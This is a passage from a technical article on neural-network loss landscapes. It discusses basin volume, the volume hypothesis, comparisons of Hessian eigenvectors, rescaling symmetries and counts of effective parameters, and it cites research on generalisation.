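If one eigenvalue is zero, the ellipsoid extends forever in that direction and its volume is infinite. The true region of low loss can also have infinite volume, so the quadratic model isn't always at fault. In the two-parameter network, the true region is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip gets narrower as w₁ grows, but its area is the same from w₁ = 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, from 100 to 1,000, and so on, so the total area is infinite.

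Multiplying only the nonzero eigenvalues doesn't give sizes that can be compared between basins with different numbers of curved directions, because three curved directions give a volume and two give an area. Leaving a direction out amounts to giving it a width of 1 in whatever units the parameters use.

### Adding a constant

Hebbar adds a constant c to every eigenvalue before multiplying them, so that none is zero. One justification is weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. A penalty of ½c times the sum of the squared parameters has curvature c in every direction, so it adds c to every eigenvalue of the total loss's Hessian.

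The other justification is a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before training. Training starts from small random weights, so parts of the basin that lie far outside their range hardly matter. Suppose the initial weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around the minimum. If we replace the sharp edge of the basin with a gradual one, by giving each point a weight of e^(−loss/T), the average weight is the product over all directions of

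√(c / (λ + c)), where c = T/σ².

This average is roughly the probability that a random network lands in the basin. An exactly degenerate direction contributes a factor of 1, since every starting point along it is equally good.

However, c can determine the answer. The next table shows how much each group of eigenvalues in the example spectrum lowers the log of this probability when T = 0.01.

| Standard deviation σ | Constant c | Ten top directions | Middle thousand | Million flattest |
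|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 48 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 35 | 1,199 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 58 | 3,454 | 47,655 |

The flattest directions dominate when the prior is wide, as they do in the plain volume. If the prior is narrow, the basin is much wider than the prior along these directions, so they hardly reduce the probability. The top ten directions then reduce it more than the million flattest do.

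The choice of c can also change which of two basins is larger. Suppose a second minimum has the same spectrum, except that its million smallest eigenvalues are 10 per cent lower and its middle thousand are three times as high. The second basin is larger by about 4,000 on the log scale when c = 0.0001, but the first is larger by about 50 when c = 0.001. Weight decay supplies a definite value for c. The prior is less definite, because weights often grow during training and researchers don't have to use the weights' initial range to set it.

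### Measuring along random directions

One can also measure the basin without the Hessian. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) started at a trained network's parameters, moved in a random direction until the loss passed 0.1, and recorded the distance r. The average of rᴺ over many random directions, multiplied by V_N, estimates the basin's volume, where N is the number of parameters and V_N is the volume of the unit ball in N dimensions.

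Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, adapted this method to a network's behaviour. They replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the perturbed network's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. Like the behavioural loss, it ignores the true labels and is zero at the trained network. Their neighbourhood contains every network that can be reached from the original along a straight line on which the average divergence stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). They call the size of this neighbourhood the local volume.

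Measuring only along straight lines misses much of a curved valley. In the two-parameter network, a straight line from (1, 1) along the flat direction leaves the region with loss below 0.01 after a distance of 0.53, although the valley is infinitely long.

Averaging rᴺ over infinitely many random directions would give the exact volume of the neighbourhood, but Scherlis and Belrose found that with any practical number of directions, the estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. A random direction has a small component along every eigenvector, so its curvature is close to the average eigenvalue. In the example spectrum, that average is 0.00021, which puts the edge about 9.8 away for a threshold of 0.01. But a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of about 44.5, because that radius depends on the product of the eigenvalues. Raising the ratio of these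 two distances to the power of 1,001,010 gives an error of roughly 660,000 orders of magnitude.

The flattest directions determine the volume, but the top ten eigenvectors supply nearly half of the average curvature, so they strongly affect how far a random line can go. The exact average comes from extremely rare lines that run almost entirely along flat directions, and a sample of a few thousand will not include any. Even a line orthogonal to the top ten eigenvectors would give an estimate about 520,000 orders of magnitude too low.

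### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing more directions that are probably flat. They draw a random direction u, stretch it with a matrix P to get v = Pu, and measure the distance r along v. They then divide rᴺ by ‖v‖ᴺ to correct for choosing some directions too often. P must have determinant 1 so that it changes the shape of the neighbourhood but not its volume.

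For an ellipsoid, the ideal P stretches each eigenvector in proportion to 1/√λ. In the stretched coordinates the ellipsoid is a ball, so every line gives the exact volume. Computing this P for a real network would require all the eigenvalues, including the tiny ones. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimated the diagonal of the Hessian from the running averages of each parameter's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already records.

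To decide which P works best, they looked for the one that gave the largest estimate. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a thousand times too large. Estimates can therefore be far too low but are almost never too high by such a large factor, so the largest estimate is the most accurate.

In a 4,810-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits, stretching by the diagonal of the Hessian raised the estimate considerably, and Adam's averages worked about as well. Surprisingly, the full Hessian of the KL divergence hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the flattest directions at the trained network may not quite align with the longest directions of the neighbourhood. If so, even knowing every eigenvector would not be enough to measure the neighbourhood's size.

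Some neighbourhoods still had infinite volume. In the digit classifier, for example, the weights attached to pixels that are always blank can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replaced plain volume with the probability that a network drawn from the initialisation distribution falls in the neighbourhood. They used the same prior as Hebbar's constant, but applied it to the measured distances instead of the eigenvalues.

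For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated this probability at

1 in 10^360,000,000,

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They measured the divergence on 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens in total. The figure corresponds to nearly 12 decimal digits for each parameter, whereas an ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven. The true probability may therefore be much higher, which is possible because the estimate is in effect a lower bound. But part of the figure could also reflect weights that have grown well beyond their initial range, which makes the trained network less likely under the prior even if it needs little precision.

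The estimated probability fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more smoothly, as expected if a network that has learned more is harder to find by chance.

### Networks that generalise well and badly

A network that fits its training data can still do badly on new examples. Huang and colleagues produced such networks by "poisoning" the training, which means adding a second set of examples and training the network to misclassify them. On photographs of house numbers, a normal ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly. On new images, the normal network was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent.

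The good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the bad ones. Small differences in width can produce a gap this large when there are many dimensions. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a basin that is 9 per cent wider in every direction is 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the divergence on 1,024 images and sampled 1,000 directions. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction for flat directions. The same was true when they used ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically.

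However, the poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on ordinary held-out images and the loss on the images used for poisoning also diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first slows learning, which keeps the network simple for longer, and only later makes it memorise. A larger volume can therefore mean that a network has learned less, so comparisons make sense only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

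In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) also found smaller basins for poisoned networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually even when the wrongly labelled examples made up only about 3 per cent of the original number. They used the plain average over 500 directions and argue that its errors don't matter if the differences between basins are larger. But in the quadratic model the plain average mostly reflects the average curvature, so it could show that the poisoned networks are steeper without showing that their basins have less volume. The agreement between the plain and corrected estimates for the ConvNeXt classifier is therefore important, although even the corrected estimate may be far from the true volume.

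### The volume hypothesis

These comparisons matter because of the volume hypothesis, the idea that training tends to find solutions that generalise well because they fill more of parameter space. If it is right, how well a network generalises depends mainly on its architecture, more than on the details of gradient descent. Huang and colleagues had found that a VGG13 image classifier generalised well with each of 13 training methods, two of which did not follow the gradient. They took this as a sign that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of method.

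Scherlis and Belrose state the hypothesis as a comparison of two ratios. Let A and B be two sets of networks that both fit the training data, such as those that generalise well and those that don't. Then

P(A)/P(B) = [μ(A)/μ(B)] × [d(A)/d(B)].

P is the probability that training ends in a set, and μ is the probability that a random initial network is in it. The remaining factor, d, is the average amount by which training has raised the probability density within the set. The volume hypothesis holds for A and B if their volumes differ by a larger ratio than their densities do, even at the end of training.

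A stricter version fails inside a single basin. Under it, d depends only on the training loss, so training amounts to choosing at random among the networks that fit. But gradient descent removes the initial spread along steep directions much sooner than along flat ones, so two points with the same loss can have very different densities. Random noise would correct this if it were equally strong in all directions, but the noise in SGD is stronger along steep directions.

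The hypothesis also doesn't imply that a larger basin always generalises better. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST digits and others on only 60 of them. The first group classified 97.7 per cent of new digits correctly and the second 67.5 per cent. Both groups fitted the 60 digits, but the less accurate networks had larger basins when measured using the loss on those digits alone. This supports the idea that training finds large basins. In their account, more data helps by shrinking or removing the basins that generalise badly.

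On two other tasks, separating points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training on the larger datasets did not always find the largest of the measured basins. The volume hypothesis could still be true, because many small basins can have a large total volume. But this is difficult to test, because the total is much harder to measure than the size of one basin. In the arithmetic task, basins also shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while accuracy on new problems rose sharply.

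### Choosing networks at random

The most direct test is to draw networks at random, keep those that classify every training example correctly, and measure how well they generalise. If volume explains generalisation, these networks should generalise about as well as trained ones.

An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found that random networks classify new images about as well as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the initial weights. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks with each method. With the earlier study's initialisation, the random networks averaged 82.8 per cent accuracy on new images and the SGD networks averaged 83.6 per cent. With a standard initialisation, the SGD networks reached 96.3 per cent, while the random networks did no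 better than before. The earlier study's initial weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network classified every training image correctly, and SGD practically stopped learning.

Widening the networks also improved SGD's results, but it did not improve those of random choice or change the chance of drawing a network that fitted the training images. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data perfectly, it improved nearly all of them. Networks that generalise as well as SGD's must therefore be a small fraction of all those that fit the data.

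These tests used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of images. With two classes, randomly guessing all 32 labels correctly would happen about once in four billion attempts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more data and reached the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In four tasks, the most common networks with low training loss generalised at least as well as those trained with SGD, although the advantage faded in networks 1,000 units wide.

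In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. How strongly it must steer away from a combination shows how common that combination is. The largest runs took over three weeks. The next table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, on MNIST.

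| Training images | Most common network that fits | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Full-batch gradient descent's lead shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, and SGD's from 27.4 to 6.7. The leads shrank for all three architectures, on both MNIST and pictures of clothing, as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data is scarce and that volume explains more as data grows.

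The trend looks less clear if we count errors. With 30 images, the most common network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. Relative to SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Neither gap had closed at 600 images, which is still a very small dataset. Pakman and colleagues also point out that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones. The evidence so far suggests that volume explains part of generalisation, but it doesn't show how large that part is for a modern network.

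### The floor or the walls?

It is also unclear which feature of a basin should count as its size. Hebbar's account of information loss compares basins by the dimension of their flat floors. If the floors extend to infinity, the basin whose floor has more dimensions should be infinitely larger, however steep the walls are.

The opposing view is that training has to reach the bottom of a basin first. A narrow basin is hard to reach even if its bottom is wide and flat, while a broad one is easy to reach even if its lowest part is a single point. On this view, the size of the nonzero eigenvalues matters as well as their number.

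Consider two basins in a model with 100 parameters. The first has ten Hessian eigenvalues of zero and ninety of 100, while the second has a hundred eigenvalues of 1 and so no flat directions. With a prior of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 1, the second basin is more probable by a factor of about e¹⁷³. The first gains as the threshold shrinks, because only ninety of its directions get narrower, but it overtakes the second only when the threshold falls below about 10⁻¹⁸. The number of flat directions determines which basin is more probable in the limit that defines the local learning coefficient, but at realistic thresholds the curvature of the other directions can easily matter more.

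In Hebbar's own small experiments, the dimension of the floor was a poor predictor of where training ended, which is another reason not to rely on the floor alone. But the volume below a loss threshold is not quite the right measure of the walls either, because where gradient descent ends depends on which starting points lead to each basin, and many of these may lie far above the threshold. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, perhaps with the training Jacobian. This would test the volume hypothesis much more directly than measuring the size of the final neighbourhood.

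## How can two minima be compared through their top eigenvectors?

Two trained networks whose top eigenvectors overlap are sensitive to similar parameter changes, but they may still compute different functions. Networks that compute the same function can also have very different top eigenvectors, because rescaling a hidden unit can change the Hessian without changing the function. A useful comparison has to account for such symmetries and also examine the region between the two minima.

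### A procedure

Suppose networks A and B have the same architecture, with N parameters each. One can compare them in six steps:

1. Align the hidden units, since B may have learned the same units as A in a different order.
2. Use the same inputs and the same type of loss for both networks. With the behavioural loss, each network is at a minimum even if its training stopped early.
3. Compute the top k eigenvectors at each minimum.
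4. Measure how much the two sets overlap, and compare the result with chance.
5. Split the displacement from A to B into a part along A's top eigenvectors and a part along the flatter directions.
6. Measure the loss along a path from A to B.

The first step matters because swapping hidden units can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Take a network with output ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x). The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give |x|, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. Sagun and colleagues warned that a barrier between two trained networks may result only from such a swap. Reordering the units also reorders the entries of every eigenvector, so two copies of one network could seem to have unrelated top eigenvectors even though their eigenvalues are identical.

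*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that the query and key matrices of a transformer's attention head can be rotated together without changing the head's scores. Like reordering, this rotation changes the Hessian's eigenvectors but preserves its eigenvalues, so aligning two transformers requires finding the right rotation for each head as well as the right order.

For the fourth step, let u₁, …, u_k be A's top eigenvectors and v₁, …, v_k be B's. Then

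overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)².

The overlap between two minima, A and B, can be measured as the average squared length of A's top k unit eigenvectors after projection onto the span of B's top k. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random sets of k directions in N dimensions, the expected value is k/N, or 0.00001 for ten directions in a million dimensions.

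Even a network compared with itself may score less than 1, because the eigenvectors are estimated from a sample of data. The 24-degree tilt that Vigna and Bontemps found with a smaller sample corresponds to an overlap of roughly 0.83. The choice of k can also affect the score. If eigenvalues k and k + 1 are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can swap their eigenvectors, so it is safer to choose k at a gap in the spectrum or to report the overlap for a range of k.

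In the quadratic model around A, any other point with equally low loss must be displaced from A almost entirely along flat directions. This model can be misleading over long distances. In the two-parameter network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but 40 per cent of the squared displacement between them lies along the top eigenvector at (1, 1), so the quadratic model there gives a loss of about 33 at (10, 0.1). The loss on the straight line between the two points rises to 2.05 halfway, although a curved valley of zero loss connects them. A barrier on the straight line between two minima therefore doesn't show that they are separate, although low loss along the whole line does show that they are connected.

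### Solutions found with large and small batches

Sagun and colleagues used this kind of path test in a dispute about batch size. Earlier researchers had argued that training with large batches ends in narrow basins, separate from the wider ones reached with small batches. Results from a convolutional network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits partly supported this claim. After the same number of steps, the largest Hessian eigenvalues were larger with batches of 512 than with batches of 10.

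To test whether the basins are separate, Sagun and colleagues trained an AlexNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, then for another 25,000 steps with batches of 32. The loss jumped at the switch, as if training had left one basin for another, and the final accuracy was about one percentage point higher. But the straight line between the endpoints of the two phases crossed no barrier, so they concluded that both endpoints were in the same basin. They attribute the jump to the extra noise in small batches, which pushes the parameters back and forth along the steep directions until they settle elsewhere in the same low region.

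The second run started where the first one ended. Sagun and colleagues chose this design to avoid swapped hidden units, but it also makes a connection more likely, and it can't show that independently trained networks are connected. They did not split the displacement between the two minima into steep and flat parts. Instead, they inferred from the lack of a barrier and the large number of flat directions that the connection runs through those directions.

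### Why independently trained networks overlap

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, compared networks trained from different random starting points. They used five independently trained networks for each of several versions of the image classifiers LeNet5, ResNet18 and VGG11, and computed the top eigenvectors of the Hessian separately for each layer. In a given layer, the top k eigenvectors of two such networks overlapped far more than they would by chance, even though the networks' weights are usually nearly perpendicular. The overlap was highest when k was close to the layer's number of outputs, which was 120 in one layer of LeNet5 and 64 in one layer of ResNet18.

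Their explanation starts from K-FAC, which approximates a layer's Hessian using one small matrix for its outputs and another for its inputs x. The input matrix is the average of xxᵀ. In most layers the inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so their mean x̄ is large compared with the variation around it. The input matrix is then close to x̄x̄ᵀ, which has rank one. In their fully connected networks, the squared cosine between x̄ and the input matrix's top eigenvector averaged 0.997.

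If we arrange a top eigenvector of the layer in the shape of its weight matrix, it is therefore approximately

u x̄ᵀ,

where u is a pattern across the layer's outputs. The individual patterns can differ completely between two networks. But a layer with m outputs has only m perpendicular patterns, and together they span every possible pattern. So the top m eigenvectors span all changes of the form u x̄ᵀ in both networks, and the overlap at k = m is about the squared cosine between the two mean inputs.

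The first layer's mean input depends only on the data, so it is the same in both networks and the overlap is close to 1 whatever labels they have learned. In later layers, the overlap can be high simply because the mean activations are positive. Suppose the entries of x̄ in the two networks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their expected product is 1/4 and their expected square is 1/3, so in a wide layer the cosine is about 0.75 and the overlap is about 0.56. With 400 inputs, the chance level k/N would be only 0.0025.

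A high overlap at k = m may therefore show only that two layers receive similar average inputs, not that they process those inputs similarly. The overlap was weaker when Wu and colleagues used batch normalisation, which keeps the mean activations near zero. Their simple explanation also doesn't hold for the early layers of deeper networks. Testing whether two networks have learned the same function would require comparing the patterns u, with aligned hidden units and a smaller k. A better baseline than random directions would be the overlap between networks known to compute different functions, such as one trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels.

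### What plots of the loss leave out

Researchers often compare minima by plotting the loss on a plane through each one, spanned by two random directions. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows why these plots mislead. If the entries of both directions are independent standard normal numbers, the expected curvature along each axis is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the expected cross term is zero. When this sum is positive, the average plot is a round bowl, whatever the shape of the loss.

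The example spectrum and a spectrum with 21 eigenvalues of 10 and a million zeros both have a total curvature of 210, so on average they would give the same random plot. Random plots also hide negative curvature. For a test function with 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 800 of −1, only about 0.5 per cent of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle, a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

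Böttcher and Wheeler then plotted the loss of two image classifiers along the eigenvectors with the largest and the most negative eigenvalues. ResNet-56 had eigenvalues from −16.4 to 5,007.9, and DenseNet-121 from −109.1 to 1,937.5. Both networks appeared to be at minima when plotted along random directions but at saddle points when plotted along these eigenvectors, although they classified every training image correctly. For DenseNet-121, moving along the direction of negative curvature lowered the training loss more than tenfold. The loss on new images was relatively high at that lower point, so moving there would not have improved the network.

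A plot along the top Hessian eigenvectors at minimum A shows how the loss rises in its steepest directions, but it doesn't show where minimum B is. A random plane doesn't show this either, because with millions of parameters it contains almost none of the displacement between the two networks. A plot that compares the two minima should have one axis running from A to B, and the other can follow a top eigenvector.

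Measuring along top eigenvectors may also take less computation than sampling every direction. In *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026) studied how adding a training example changes the loss around a transformer with 107 million parameters. They averaged the squared change over random perturbations, either in all directions or only within a subspace of top eigenvectors with less than a millionth of the dimensions. The two averages nearly agreed for perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less per coordinate, but differed strongly at 0.01.

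This agreement is weak evidence that the top eigenvectors capture the change. Both averages include the squared change in loss at the unperturbed parameters, which is the same for every choice of directions. For small enough perturbations this term dominates, so the two averages would agree even if the subspace were random. The perturbations also differ greatly in length. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the length is about 10 when all the parameters are perturbed, but about 0.007 within 45 directions. A comparison with random subspaces of the same dimension would show what the top eigenvectors add.

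### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic problem in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A minimum's sharpness can change while the function stays the same. The three points in the next table all give the two-parameter network the same function.

| Weights | Top eigenvalue | Other eigenvalue | Top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) |
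| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0 | (0.01, 1.00) |
| (0.1, 10) | 100.01 | 0 | (1.00, 0.01) |

The overlap between the top eigenvectors at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The overlap between those at (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is 0.0004. Judging by the eigenvectors alone, a reader would conclude that these networks have nothing in common.

The same can happen in any ReLU network. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α changes the Hessian H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. In the example, α = 10 turns a Hessian whose entries are all 1 into one with 0.01 and 100 on the diagonal. Dinh and colleagues used this formula to prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima whose Hessians have arbitrarily large top eigenvalues.

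In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Dividing the weights of every layer but one by β, and scaling up the remaining layer to keep the network's function the same, multiplies the curvature within the divided layers by β². If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can raise at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen value. For instance, if the rank is 50,000 and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, rescaling can make at least 49,000 eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

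Measuring how far the loss can rise within a fixed distance doesn't solve the problem. At (0.1, 10), a step of length 0.1 can set the first weight to zero and raise the loss to 0.5. From (1, 1), a step of the same length raises the loss by at most about 0.011.

*Directions That Don't Drift* proves that the gradient is always perpendicular to directions of exact continuous symmetry. In the two-parameter network, training in very small steps therefore keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. A network that starts with two nearly equal positive weights ends near (1, 1). To reach weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1), it would have to start with w₁² − w₂² = 99.99. Networks with the same initialisation and training method may thus have comparable scales, but different initial scales, large steps or weight decay can make the scales less comparable.

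*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the objection would count equally against gradient descent, which depends on the choice of coordinates too. A difference in top eigenvalues can therefore matter for how two networks train even when it gives no information about their functions.

### What survives a change of coordinates

Dinh and colleagues also considered describing the same minimum with new parameters η, where θ = g(η). At a point where the gradient is zero, the new Hessian is

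H_η = Jᵀ H J,

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. If J is invertible, H_η has the same rank as H, so the number of zero eigenvalues stays the same. The sizes of the other eigenvalues can change freely.

Suppose we measure the million flattest directions of the example spectrum in units 1,000 times larger. A step of 1 in the new units is a step of 1,000 in the old ones, so the curvature rises by a factor of a million, from 0.00001 to 10. The network now has 1,000,010 top eigenvectors instead of ten. An exactly degenerate direction would still have zero curvature.

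Away from a minimum, a change of coordinates can remove even the Hessian's zero eigenvalues. For example, the loss L = θ has no curvature, but with θ = η + η² its second derivative in η is 2. A network is always at a minimum of its own behavioural loss, so the number of exactly degenerate directions of that loss doesn't depend on the coordinates. Arjevani similarly distinguishes the zero directions, which don't depend on how length is measured in parameter space, from the eigenvalues, which do.

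Numerical methods cannot determine the number of exactly zero eigenvalues, which stays the same under a change of coordinates. They can easily measure the large eigenvalues, but these depend on the units.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces the problem to an unstated metric, the rule that assigns lengths to steps. If the matrix M represents the metric, the eigenvalues are the values of λ that satisfy Hv = λMv. A change of coordinates turns H into JᵀHJ and M into JᵀMJ but leaves λ unchanged. In the example, a step of 1 in the new units still has length 1,000, so the curvature per unit of length is still 0.00001. But (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinate system, and their eigenvalues still differ if the metric is ordinary distance.

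### Measures that allow for rescaling

One solution is to measure each weight's change relative to the weight's size. If u₁ and u₂ are the fractional changes in the two weights, the Hessian with respect to them has entries wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ. At (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), these entries all equal 1, so the top eigenvalue is 2 and the top eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71) at all three points, and the overlap is 1. The method works for any rescaling of ReLU units, although a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to the comparison.

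Relative flatness uses a similar idea, combining the curvature of a layer with the size of its weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) relies on this measure because it does not change under the layer-by-layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends it to convolutional layers.

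*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) points out that the measure can change even when a classifier's decisions do not. One version multiplies the squared size of the final layer's weights by the average of (1 − ‖p‖²)‖φ‖², where p contains the predicted probabilities and φ contains the inputs to that layer. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Doubling the final layer's weights changes these to about 0.99 and 0.01 and reduces the measure by nearly half, but every predicted class stays the same.

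*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, which removes the effect of multiplying the whole Hessian by a constant but not the effect of changing the scale in only some directions. In the example with larger units, the spectrum changes from ten dominant eigenvalues to more than a million equal ones.

Another option is a metric based on the network's behaviour. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures sharpness with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the predicted probabilities change when the parameters do. This accounts for rescaling of the parameters, but Dinh and colleagues had already noted that such a metric gives zero length to movement along a symmetry. It also adds little to the behavioural comparison. The Fisher matrix is the Hessian of the KL divergence from the network's own predictions,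 so relative to this metric, every direction that affects the predictions has a curvature of 1, and only the number of these directions can differ between minima.

A fixed prior over the weights keeps more of the information, because it assigns different probability densities to different scales. If every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point (1, 1) has a density about e⁴⁹ times that of (10, 0.1). One can therefore represent each function by its most probable version, which in a ReLU network means rescaling each hidden unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. Rescaling this way during the alignment step moves both points to (1, 1).

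For transformers, such a rule would have to cover every parameter change that leaves an attention head's output the same. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that meaningful sharpness measures for transformers must treat all equivalent parameter settings as a single point.

Even on a common scale, the flatter of two minima doesn't necessarily generalise better. *Flatness is a False Friend* argues that weight decay, which shrinks the weights and often helps networks generalise, should increase the Hessian's sharpness. Under cross-entropy, smaller weights make a classifier less confident, which raises the curvature.

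Comparing outputs addresses the question of function more directly. A small step along an eigenvector v changes the output on input x by an amount proportional to ∇f(x)·v, and these changes form a pattern across the inputs. One can compare these patterns between two networks without aligning their hidden units, even if their architectures differ. In the two-parameter network, the pattern is proportional to x at all three points in the table. In larger ReLU networks, rescaling can still change which pattern belongs to the top eigenvector, but it doesn't change the full set of patterns that small steps can produce.

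## How many effective parameters does a degenerate Hessian imply?

The example spectrum implies either ten effective parameters or more than a million, depending on what "effective" means. Researchers use four main counts, which measure different things.

| Count | What it measures | In the example spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Rank above a cut-off | How many directions curve more than a chosen amount | 10, 1,010 or 1,001,010 |
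| Effective number of parameters | How many directions the data pin down, given a prior | 110 to 501,000 for the priors below |
| Intrinsic dimension | How large a random subspace must be for training to succeed in it | 1,001,010 for an exact solution, fewer with a tolerance |
| Twice the local learning coefficient | How fast the basin shrinks as the loss threshold goes to zero | 1,001,010 |

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy problem in which all four counts agree. A model has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the next to 2, and so on up to 10, and the loss is the squared error in these ten sums. The loss curves equally along ten directions, one for each group, and is flat along the other 990. The Hessian has rank 10, training succeeds in a random ten-dimensional subspace, the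 local learning coefficient is 5 (half the rank), and the effective number of parameters is close to 10 under a wide prior. The counts differ when many eigenvalues are small but not zero, or when the quadratic model fails.

### Counting directions in part

With a cut-off of 0.001, an eigenvalue of 0.0011 counts as a whole parameter and one of 0.0009 as none. In 1992 David MacKay used a smoother count for neural networks, which Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived for deep ones:

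N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

An eigenvalue much larger than α adds almost 1, an eigenvalue equal to α adds ½, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing.

The constant α comes from a prior. Suppose each parameter has a normal prior with variance 1/α, and the data add curvature λ along some eigenvector. In the quadratic model, the variance in that direction falls from 1/α to 1/(λ + α), so the data remove a fraction λ/(λ + α) of it. The sum of these fractions over all eigenvectors gives the number of directions that the data have determined. Here λ is the curvature of the total loss over the training set. If λ is instead the curvature of the average loss over n examples, α is the prior's precision (one over its variance) divided by n.

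| α | Ten top directions | Middle thousand | Million flattest | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 91 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 909 | 999 | 1,918 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 1,000 | 500,000 | about 501,000 |

A thousand times more data would therefore raise the count from 1,918 to about 501,000, if the spectrum of the average loss stayed the same. More data can constrain directions that the prior determines when the dataset is small.

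Maddox and colleagues compute only the leading eigenvalues, on the grounds that the near-zero ones add little, but small eigenvalues can add up. At α = 0.01, the top 1,010 eigenvalues of the example spectrum contribute 919 to N_eff, less than half the total. In a power-law spectrum with λᵢ = 10/i and 168 million parameters, only 1,000 eigenvalues are at least 0.01, but N_eff at α = 0.01 is about 12,000. Negative eigenvalues can also distort N_eff, since an eigenvalue of −0.009 would contribute −9 at α = 0.01. The Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore safer to use, because it has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses.

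In their main experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, N_eff fell along with the test loss, even though the number of parameters kept growing. They conclude that, of two networks with the same training error, the one with the lower N_eff is preferable.

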